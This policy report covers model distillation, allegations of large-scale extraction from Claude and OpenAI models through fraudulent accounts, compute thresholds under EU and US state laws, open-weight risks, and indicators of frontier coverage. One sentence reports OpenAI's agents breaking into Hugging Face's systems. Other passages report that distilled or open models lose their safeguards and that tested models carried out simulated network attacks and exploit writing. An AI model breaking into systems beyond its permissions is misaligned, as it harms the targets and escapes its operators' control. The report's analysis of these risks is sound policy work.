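A developer gives many questions or tasks to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves its answers, often with its reasoning. The developer discards the wrong answers and trains another model, the student, to reproduce the rest. The teacher can also score the student's own attempts, and those scores serve as a reward for reinforcement learning.

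A developer with full access to the teacher can transfer more than one who sees only its written answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. If the teacher gives one word 70%, another 20% and a third 10%, its written answer shows only the selected word, but the student can be trained on all three probabilities. Training minimises −Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's probability for each token and q is the student's. This sum is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

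Developers often distil their own models. Meta, for example, trained its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI. Developers can also distil another developer's model if the owner allows it, as DeepSeek does in its licence for R1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading American labs founded, classes both practices as authorised in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The current dispute is about developers who extract outputs against the provider's terms, usually through accounts that hide their identity.

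It is sometimes hard to tell whether use is authorised. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. A buyer that far removed may not know whether anyone consented. Authorisation makes no difference to a compute threshold, because training the student model takes the same number of operations either way.

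### How much capability passes over

DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher model's measured performance with 40% fewer parameters and, according to Epoch AI, 3% of the training compute. Both models were tiny by current standards, and the tests covered only language understanding.

In its January 2025 R1 paper, DeepSeek reported fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. It was further behind on graduate-level science questions, at 62.1% against 71.5%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, it scored only 47.0% on the mathematics competition. At that size, distillation took less compute than reinforcement learning and produced a better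 model.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had barely improved on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but little of its knowledge.

Distillation probably works best when the student already has most of the relevant knowledge and the teacher's examples show it how to reason. A distilled model can therefore do very well on popular benchmarks but fall short elsewhere. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern: it nearly matched Mythos Preview on public competition problems but scored about half as much on CAISI's private PortBench. Training towards public tests could produce the same results, so they do not measure the effect of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White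 House science and technology director, wrote in an April 2026 memo that copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation from a frontier model improved student models' abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning carrying over from one subject to another. It gives no figures, so the effect could be small. If the effect is large, a provider cannot keep dangerous capabilities from spreading just by blocking questions on dangerous subjects. Anthropic also warns that the teacher model's safeguards do not transfer to the student.

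### Accusations and replies

Accusations of distillation began before R1. Just Security reports that in 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. After R1's release, David Sacks, then a White House adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI made a similar accusation to American lawmakers.

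Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave detailed figures later in February. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese companies. Its evidence included IP addresses, payment methods shared between accounts, and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

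By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
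| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures measure traffic, which is a poor guide to how much a student model learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off its answers as their models' work and kept exchanges for training.

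On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of running distillation campaigns. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million left out the cost of distilled data. They also judged that the campaigns went ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not allege that the government directed them.

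MeriTalk reports that the agencies estimate the scale at billions of tokens across millions of interactions. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. Distillation could still be central to post-training, where DeepSeek's own experiment showed that 800,000 good examples can substantially improve a model.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.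 In an earlier statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Distilling those models would be authorised where their licences allow it, so the comparison only partly answers the American complaint.

In the earlier statement, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from an Anthropic model, but CyberScoop notes that he gave no details of how the government knew. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited a new architecture. Moonshot says its structural changes made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports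 Huang's denial. It also reports that Dean Ball, a proponent of entity-based regulation who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, conceded that distillation alone could not explain K3's performance.

On 30 September, OpenAI nevertheless accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Moonshot could have both designed a more efficient model and then improved it with other companies' outputs.

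The American labs have a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders cannot inspect their logs, but some evidence comes from other sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, work by eight researchers from seven institutions suggests that Moonshot might have obtained hidden reasoning from American models, and also implicates GLM-5.2. Together, these findings make it hard to doubt that large-scale distillation happened.

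It is much less clear how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.5 in the same month as the new American limits on overseas chips, so nobody can yet separate the two effects.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and distils it into a student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The student has 50 billion parameters and trains on 16.7 trillion tokens. The teacher uses 500 billion parameters for each token it writes or scores, which takes 10^12 operations at two operations per parameter.

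| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | EU threshold (10^25) | State threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 5 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| The student's training, and the teacher writing 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| The student's training, and the teacher scoring all 16.7 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| The student's training and the teacher's training | 2.05 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

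Counting data generation makes little difference unless the teacher generates a great deal of data. It would have to generate 5 trillion tokens to push this student over the EU's threshold. Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges would reach that total only if they averaged about 33,000 tokens each, which is very long for a chat but possible for an agent working on code.

Under California's SB 53, a student model trained from scratch is not a modification of its teacher, so the compute counted for it is 5 × 10^24 operations. If the developer instead shrank the teacher by removing some of its parameters and retraining the rest, the result would arguably be a modified teacher, and all 2 × 10^26 operations would count.

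A lab that distils its own frontier model has no model-specific duties for the student model. If another company trains the student on the lab's outputs, the law does not cover that company at all.

New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of them if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The San Francisco Public Press wrote at the time that the bill reached spin-offs that could be just as risky as the leading chatbots. Later amendments seem to have removed the distillation provision.

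The provision would not have caught much distillation by outsiders anyway. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the student in the example costs about $3.5 million to train, which is below the bill's minimum. If computing cost three times as much, the student would be covered, but a new company that distilled someone else's model for $10 million would still have had no duties, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The provision would mainly have kept the leading labs' own smaller models under the law.

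The EU comes closer to counting the teacher's compute. The AI Act's recital on training compute includes synthetic data generation, as do the guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The student model could therefore fall in either of the table's middle rows, depending on how its developer used the teacher. The recital does not mention the teacher's own training, but its list of examples is open-ended, so a regulator could argue that this should count too. In some cases the result would be absurd. A university student who fine-tuned a small model on a thousand answers from the teacher would have a model above 2 × 10^26 operations. Any rule that counts the teacher's training needs a minimum, as the New York bill had.

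Counting data generation is also difficult in practice. Closed providers rarely reveal how many parameters their models have, so a developer that buys outputs can only guess how much computing was used to generate them. A developer that obtained outputs through fake accounts has a good reason not to report them at all. The Commission can avoid the problem by using its power to designate models that fall below the threshold.

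The forecasts of model counts have the same gap, because Epoch AI's compute estimates leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, that was equivalent to about 25% of the pretraining compute. A similar addition would put a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP over the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### One release, many copies

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can copy the model directly instead of reconstructing its capabilities from its answers. The developer can later delete the download page or change the licence for new versions, but cannot retrieve copies that others have already made. A company that hosts its own model can still ban abusive users or add safeguards after discovering a problem, as Anthropic did against distillation.

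Publishing the weights also gives other people control over the model's safeguards. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone who steals a model and fully controls it can train its safeguards away. People who download a model legally have the same control. The danger depends on what the model can do, and Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking. But Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in this area, according to Ruberry. A developer that discovers such an ability only after publishing the weights cannot withdraw them.

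Alibaba reported in September 2025 that its Qwen models had more than 600 million downloads and over 170,000 derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers did.

Download and derivative counts don't measure risk directly. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, while a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Many derivatives are compressed copies. But if only one in a thousand Qwen derivatives involved substantial new training, that would be 170 modified models from a single family. By comparison, Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP had only twelve developers.

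The largest open models have fewer potential hosts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them in memory takes at least 18 Nvidia H100s, so most hosts will be companies with data-centre equipment, and a regulator has some chance of finding those companies. Someone could also distil K3 into a model that runs on a laptop, and the people running that model would be much harder to find.

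### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights argue that they increase competition. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind tests preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end web coding. Nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to the commerce ministry's statement. Within days of K3's release, Moonshot had to suspend new consumer subscriptions because demand was close to exceeding its computing capacity. Open weights also benefit Moonshot by letting other hosts serve customers that it cannot. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that this wider reach may help it compete with the leading American companies.

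Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, repeat each other's tests and keep using the same version after its developer replaces it, whereas with a closed model they depend on the access its provider grants. Officials applying a frontier law can likewise evaluate an open model without its developer's cooperation. They still cannot determine its training compute from the weights alone, because the number of parameters does not show how long training lasted.

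A third benefit is independence from a few firms. The Stack reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from China, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Organisations that run a model on their own computers can also keep their data private. If Anthropic's account is right, some customers of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's hosted services had confidential material forwarded to an American company without their knowledge.

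Ball objects that open-weight models reduce the commercial return on frontier models. Ball works for a company that sells closed models, but the concern is reasonable, since those returns help pay for the next round of training. If open models reduced returns enough, fewer companies could afford to train at the frontier, even as many more had models close to it.

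## Measuring whether the covered developers still represent the frontier

A frontier law can keep covering the same five companies while a growing share of the risk comes from other developers. The register would not show this change, because it lists only developers the law already covers. To detect it, a regulator also needs data on developers outside the law. Five indicators would provide most of that information, and public data are good enough to estimate them roughly.

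### The five indicators

Three of the indicators need a capability level, L, which is a score on an agreed set of tests. L can represent general ability or one dangerous skill, such as hacking. A developer reaches L when it releases a model that scores L or higher.

Capability coverage is the share of those developers that the law covers:

C = covered developers at or above L ÷ all developers at or above L

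The scores can come from an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula gives a developer with a thousand users the same weight as one with a hundred million, and it leaves out any developer whose models nobody has tested.

Use coverage corrects for size:

U = use served by covered developers ÷ all use

Use can be measured in users, tokens or downloads, and the results can differ greatly. Some platforms publish token counts, model repositories publish download counts, and companies occasionally announce user numbers, but no source covers the whole market. When other companies host an open-weight model, the estimates below credit that use to whoever trained the model.

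Entry lag measures how long the covered developers have a capability to themselves:

E = date the first uncovered developer reaches L − date the first covered developer reaches L

Open weights need a separate figure, measured to the date when an uncovered developer first publishes the weights of a model at that level. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies the same subtraction to open and proprietary models, and notes that the result does not measure how far open models trail the best model available. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points higher. Entry lag also depends on only two releases, so one unusual model can change it greatly.

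Threshold slack compares the cheapest known route to the level with the law's compute threshold:

S = least training compute known to reach L ÷ compute threshold

If S is below 1, at least one developer has reached the level without crossing the threshold. The data come from developers' disclosures and from outside estimates such as Epoch AI's. At a fixed level, S can only fall as methods improve, unless someone corrects an estimate. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, S falls from 6 to 1 in about a year. S may be too high because it covers only known cases, and a developer may have reached the level with less compute without disclosing it.

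The effective number of developers measures concentration:

N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here each s is one developer's share of use. If ten developers have equal shares, N is 10, and if one has nearly all the use, N is close to 1. Competition authorities use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. When only the largest share s is public, N must still lie between 1/s and 1/s². N doesn't depend on which developers hold the shares, so it can be low because one uncovered developer dominates.

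### An example with invented figures

Suppose twelve developers have reached the level, and the law covers six of them, which account for 90% of all use. Capability coverage is then 50%, and use coverage is 90%.

The six covered developers have 40, 25, 15, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of their combined use. The squares of these shares are 0.16, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.26, so the effective number of developers, N, is 1 ÷ 0.26, or 3.8. The covered market is about as concentrated as one with four equal companies. If the six uncovered developers split the remaining 10 per cent of all use equally, N for all twelve is 4.7. Doubling the number of developers adds less than one to N because the six uncovered developers have such small shares.

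Suppose also that a covered developer first reached the level in January, an uncovered developer in July, and an uncovered developer with an open-weight model in September. The entry lag is six months, or eight for open weights. If the lowest known training compute for a model at that level is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the slack is 0.4 under the state laws and 4 in the EU.

Whether this law should be reopened depends on the risk it is meant to reduce. An official who looked only at use coverage would probably leave it alone, but one who looked only at capability coverage, or at the slack under the state laws, would probably want to reopen it.

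### Which indicator for which risk

The shares hardly matter for deliberate misuse, because the attacker chooses the model. If a law covers eleven of twelve capable developers, the attacker can still use the twelfth's model. The relevant figure is the entry lag, measured at the level where the particular skill becomes dangerous, because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. This lag is especially relevant for open weights, since anyone can remove their safeguards.

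Kimi K3 shows that use coverage is a poor measure of the risk of cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI gave it a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The best American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, and the network had no active defenders, so this is far from proof that K3 could break into a well-run company. But the testers concluded that, once given access, it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, from Z.ai, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could use GLM 5.3 this way even if it had almost no other users.

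Accidents are different because they tend to increase with use. If every model caused accidents at the same rate per unit of use, covered developers' share of accidents would equal use coverage, U. If uncovered models cause k times as many accidents per unit of use, that share becomes U ÷ (U + k(1 − U)). With 90% use coverage and k at 3, it is 75%. But k may not be above 1, since people may give weaker models less important work.

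The effective number matters most for failures that affect many users at once. If thousands of businesses depend on one model, a single bad update affects all of them, whether or not the law covers its developer. Usage is nearly irrelevant to loss of control inside a laboratory. Capability coverage at the highest level comes closest to measuring that risk, although it misses unreleased models.

### Estimates for late 2026

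There is no official list of large frontier developers under the state laws, so the estimates below are based on the assumption that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the only ones. The ranges are rough bounds, not confidence intervals.

| Indicator | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability coverage at 150 points on Epoch AI's index | 50% | 36–67% |
| Use coverage, tokens on OpenRouter | None | 4–47% |
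| Entry lag, general capability | 7 months | 3–10 months |
| Entry lag, open-weight hacking ability | 6 months | 4–7 months |
| Threshold slack near 150 points, state laws | 0.1 | 0.06–0.66 |
| Threshold slack near 150 points, EU | 1 | 0.6–6.6 |
| Effective number of developers, tokens on OpenRouter | 2.5 | 1.7–6.4 |

The capability figures come from scores that Epoch AI collected on 1 September. The scale assigns GPT-5 a score of 150, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The next table applies the two formulas at several levels.

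| Level | First reached | Developers at or above it | Covered | Capability coverage | Entry lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | December 2024 | 13 | 5 | 38% | 5 months |
| 150 | August 2025 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 8 months |
| 155 | December 2025 | 8 | 5 | 63% | 7 months |
| 157 | March 2026 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 4 months |
| 160 | April 2026 | 2 | 2 | 100% | Over 4 months |

The covered developers include everyone at the highest capability level, but only about a third of those whose models have abilities that the leaders had in 2024. On these figures, coverage would look adequate for a law aimed at the newest dangers, but a law aimed at dangers that began with GPT-5 would miss half of the developers whose models pose them.

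The result at 150 is fairly uncertain. Given the index's error margins, Thinking Machines may fall just short of that level and MiniMax may reach it, so the number of developers could be from nine to eleven. The number covered is also uncertain, because Meta may never have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, while Alibaba, which easily passes the revenue test, may have done so. The covered share could therefore be as low as four developers out of eleven or as high as six out of nine.

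The lags seem to shorten steadily from eight months to four, but this trend would not hold if the last threshold were one point higher, at 158. OpenAI reached that score in March, and no uncovered developer had matched it by 1 September, nearly six months later. Kimi K3 fell just short, at 157.3.

Other estimates of the lag differ for similar reasons. Epoch AI puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026, and compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the same gap in points looks about twice as long when measured by their release dates. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports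 the shortest lag, 93 days on a measure called the Progress Index.

Waiting for open weights adds very little delay. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within eleven days of its release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November.

In July, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for a newer open-weight model.

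Threshold slack can change greatly with a small change in the score level. In data from August, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gives it a score of 149.7. At a level of 149, the slack is therefore about 0.1 under the state laws and 0.97 in the EU. At 150, V4 Pro no longer qualifies, and the lowest available compute estimate is a speculative 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which raises the slack to 0.66 under the state laws and 6.6 in the EU. The lower figures are safer to use because the index isn't precise enough to reliably distinguish 149.7 from 150. The bottom of the range comes from Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.4 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and could, within its error margin, also belong at 150.

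DeepSeek's V4 Pro is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would exceed the threshold if generating synthetic data added a quarter to its total compute, as it did for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU should also count models, not just developers. Z.ai had two models above the threshold by mid-2025, but Epoch AI estimates that its later and better GLM-4.7 used only 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Use is the hardest thing to measure. The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. It processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, and six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of them, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Even if covered developers' models handled all the rest, they would account for only 47% of use on OpenRouter.

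*Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), from the Chinese state-run site China.org.cn, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each had one model in the top nine, with 19.2 trillion tokens between them. Nvidia is not in the assumed covered set, and its rank means it had at most 10.2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had at least 9 trillion, which puts the lower bound at 4% of the total.

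These figures are weak evidence about AI use in general. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily and care about price, and the count leaves out ChatGPT, the Gemini app and companies that buy directly from a lab. Worldwide use coverage is probably much higher, but there seems to be no public figure for it. The American companies' share is also larger when measured by spending instead of tokens. In software implementation, the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro for 10%.

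The effective number of developers, N, can be calculated for the same week. *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026) gives token counts for all six Chinese models. DeepSeek's two models handled 80.5 trillion tokens, or 62% of the top nine's total, which makes N about 2.5 for those nine models. Models outside the top nine handled the other 38% of OpenRouter's traffic. If DeepSeek served all of that traffic, N would be 1.7, and if many tiny developers shared it, N would be 6.4. The market is quite concentrated in either case, but DeepSeek, which has the largest share, is probably outside the state laws.

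### How readings mislead

Public benchmarks that developers have trained towards understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. A regulator that relied on public benchmarks could therefore underestimate the entry lag by about half.

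Measured coverage can also vary widely between tests. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google, at 53. At a threshold of 54, only Anthropic and Moonshot qualified, so capability coverage was 50%. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, the five covered developers' best models passed between 3.2% and 10.8% of attempts, and no other developer got above 1.6%, so coverage at a threshold of 3% was 100%. Surge AI tested the older Kimi K3, which scored zero, and that may explain part of the difference. But on another test of professional work, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, K3.1 Pro nearly tied with Opus 5.5, at 1856 against 1866.

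An index can change after a regulator sets a threshold on it. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 in October. yaroslavvb used version 4.1 of the index for the June score, while Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* uses version 4.3.2 for the October score. Fable 5.1 is presumably not a worse model, so the tests had probably become harder. A trigger set at 55 would have represented a different level of capability in each month.

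Epoch AI's September data include nothing from Tencent, Xiaomi or StepFun. Yet *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that all three had a model among the five most used on OpenRouter in early October. If all three had reached 150 points, capability coverage at that level would fall from 50% to 38%. Comparing the developers on a capability index with those on a usage ranking is an easy way to find such gaps.

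Secrecy about compute can make the slack look larger than it is. Most closed models in Epoch AI's data have no compute estimate. Estimates are available for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai largely because those companies publish their models' sizes. They may look like the most efficient developers only because outsiders can estimate their compute. If so, the true minimum is lower than the known one. Anthropic's disclosure in December also suggested that the slack is smaller than it seems.

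Unreleased models can make the true entry lag longer or shorter than the measured one. If the leading covered developer had the capability internally *a* months before release, and the uncovered developer had it *b* months before release, the true lag is the measured lag plus *a* minus *b*. Nobody outside the companies knows either number. Outsiders usually assume, plausibly, that *a* is larger, because the leading labs test their models for longer and withhold some of them.

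Finally, token counts omit the use of open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year, so this use could include fairly capable systems. If covered developers account for 90% of counted use, and uncounted local use of models from uncovered developers equals a quarter of all counted use, the covered developers' actual share is 0.9 ÷ 1.25, or 72%.

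### Fixing a trigger level in advance

A trigger is the indicator level at which officials have agreed to reconsider the law's scope. They should write down the indicator, the level, the data source and the exact version of the test before they know the result. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can dispute the method afterwards.

The trigger has to come before the danger because changing a rule takes time. If officials worry about uncovered models at level L, need T years to respond and expect those models to improve by r points a year, the trigger should be set at L − rT. If r is 14, the frontier's rate, and a response takes nine months, the trigger is 10.5 points below L, or 154.5 for a danger that begins at 165. Uncovered developers may not improve at exactly the frontier's rate, but it is a reasonable guess. Moonshot's best score rose by 11 points in the eight months before K3,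 or about 16 a year.

Officials also have to decide how much proof to require. Suppose the trigger were a score of 155 points by any uncovered developer. By 1 September, three had central estimates above it: Moonshot at 157.3 with K3, Alibaba at 156.4 and DeepSeek at 155.2. If the rule required the whole 90% interval to be above 155, none would have counted, because K3's interval began at 154.7 and the others' began lower. Yet it is very unlikely that all three were really below 155. If their errors were independent and roughly normal, the chance would be about 0.3%. The true chance is higher because the models took many of the same tests, but a rule that examines each model separately is still too strict. It is also slow, because the lower end of K3's interval was 2.6 points below its central estimate, and gaining that much at 14 points a year takes about two months.

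Frequent checking causes the opposite problem, false alarms. If each monthly reading has a 5% chance of crossing the trigger by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Requiring two crossings in a row reduces it to under 3%. This requirement matters most for usage figures, which can change quickly. Chu reports that the leading Chinese models' token count on OpenRouter rose by 51% in a single week in October. Repeating a measurement does not help when the error persists, as it does with a contaminated benchmark, so those cases require a second, independent source.

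The right threshold for acting depends on the harm from a false alarm (F) and the harm from missing a real change (M). If p is the probability that the covered developers no longer represent the frontier, acting has an expected harm of (1 − p)F and waiting has an expected harm of pM, so acting is better when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If the trigger only starts a review by a few officials, and a miss would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. If the trigger immediately imposed heavy duties on dozens of small developers, the two harms might be equal, and the threshold would be 50%.

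The harm from false and late alarms is hard to quantify. A false alarm wastes a small office's time, may burden companies that pose little danger, and makes people less willing to believe the next alarm. The harm from a late alarm can be permanent, because nobody can recall open weights. This is a good reason to set a lower alarm threshold for the hacking ability of open-weight models than for a fall in use coverage, which a regulator can still correct the following year.

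A proposed trigger can be tested on old data before anyone adopts it. If a rule from 2024 had called for a review whenever the entry lag fell below three months, DeepSeek's R1 would have triggered one in January 2025, because it reached 139 points 34 days after OpenAI's o1. But o1 had also reached 142 points, and no uncovered developer reached that level until Alibaba did in July, seven months after o1. A rule that required a short lag at both levels would not have triggered a review. Checking the second level would have delayed any review by at most two months, because the three-month limit at 142 points expired in mid-March.

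## Designation of very large platforms and gatekeepers in the EU

When a measurement shows that a law no longer covers the right companies, officials need a legal way to add the missing ones. The European Commission has done this for large internet companies since 2023 under two laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content and other harms spread through online services, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers companies so powerful that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Under both, the heaviest duties begin only after the Commission formally designates a service.

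### Very large services under the DSA

The DSA requires online platforms and search engines, except those run by small firms, to publish their average monthly number of EU users at least every six months. The Commission designates services with at least 45 million such users, a tenth of the EU's population, as "very large" online platforms or search engines. If the population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must reset the threshold to a tenth of the new total. Designated services take on extra duties four months after the Commission notifies them. They must assess and reduce risks such as those to minors and elections, pay for independent audits, and give researchers access to data.

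Companies supply the user numbers, but Article 33, reproduced in Legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, also lets the Commission rely on other information available to it. The Commission must end a designation once a service has stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year.

The European Commission's first list, announced in April 2023, had 17 platforms and two search engines. The Commission has since added ten services and removed one, the adult site Stripchat, so its list of November 2026 has 28. About 20 companies, nearly half of them not American, run these services, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The newest entries, from August 2026, are ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox. Roblox reported 46.6 million users, so a count 4% lower would have kept it off the list.

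### Gatekeepers under the DMA

A gatekeeper under Article 3 of the DMA has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and consumers, and holds an entrenched and durable position or soon will. The service must belong to one of ten listed types, which include search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants.

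These requirements are hard to measure directly, so the Act presumes that a company meets them if it reaches certain numerical thresholds. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

| | DSA | DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the company | Not considered | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year |
| Size of the service | 45 million monthly EU users | 45 million monthly consumers and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in each of the last three years |
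| Company's possible defence | The count is wrong, or the law does not cover this type of service | The service passes the tests but is not really an entrenched gateway |
| Designation below the numbers | No | Yes, after a market investigation |
| Time to comply | Four months | Six months |
| Designated by November 2026 | 28 services, about 20 companies | 23 services, seven companies |

A company that passes the DMA's tests has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to decide. *22 Core Platform Services For 6 Gateekepers* (Ribera Martínez, 2023) reports that seven companies notified the Commission on 4 July 2023. In September the Commission designated six of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) for 22 services. Samsung, the seventh, persuaded the Commission that its web browser was not an important gateway. The other six had to comply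 by March 2024, eight months after they notified.

The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* records three changes since then. In 2024 the Commission added Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, and the travel site Booking.com. In April 2025 it removed Facebook Marketplace, which no longer had enough business users.

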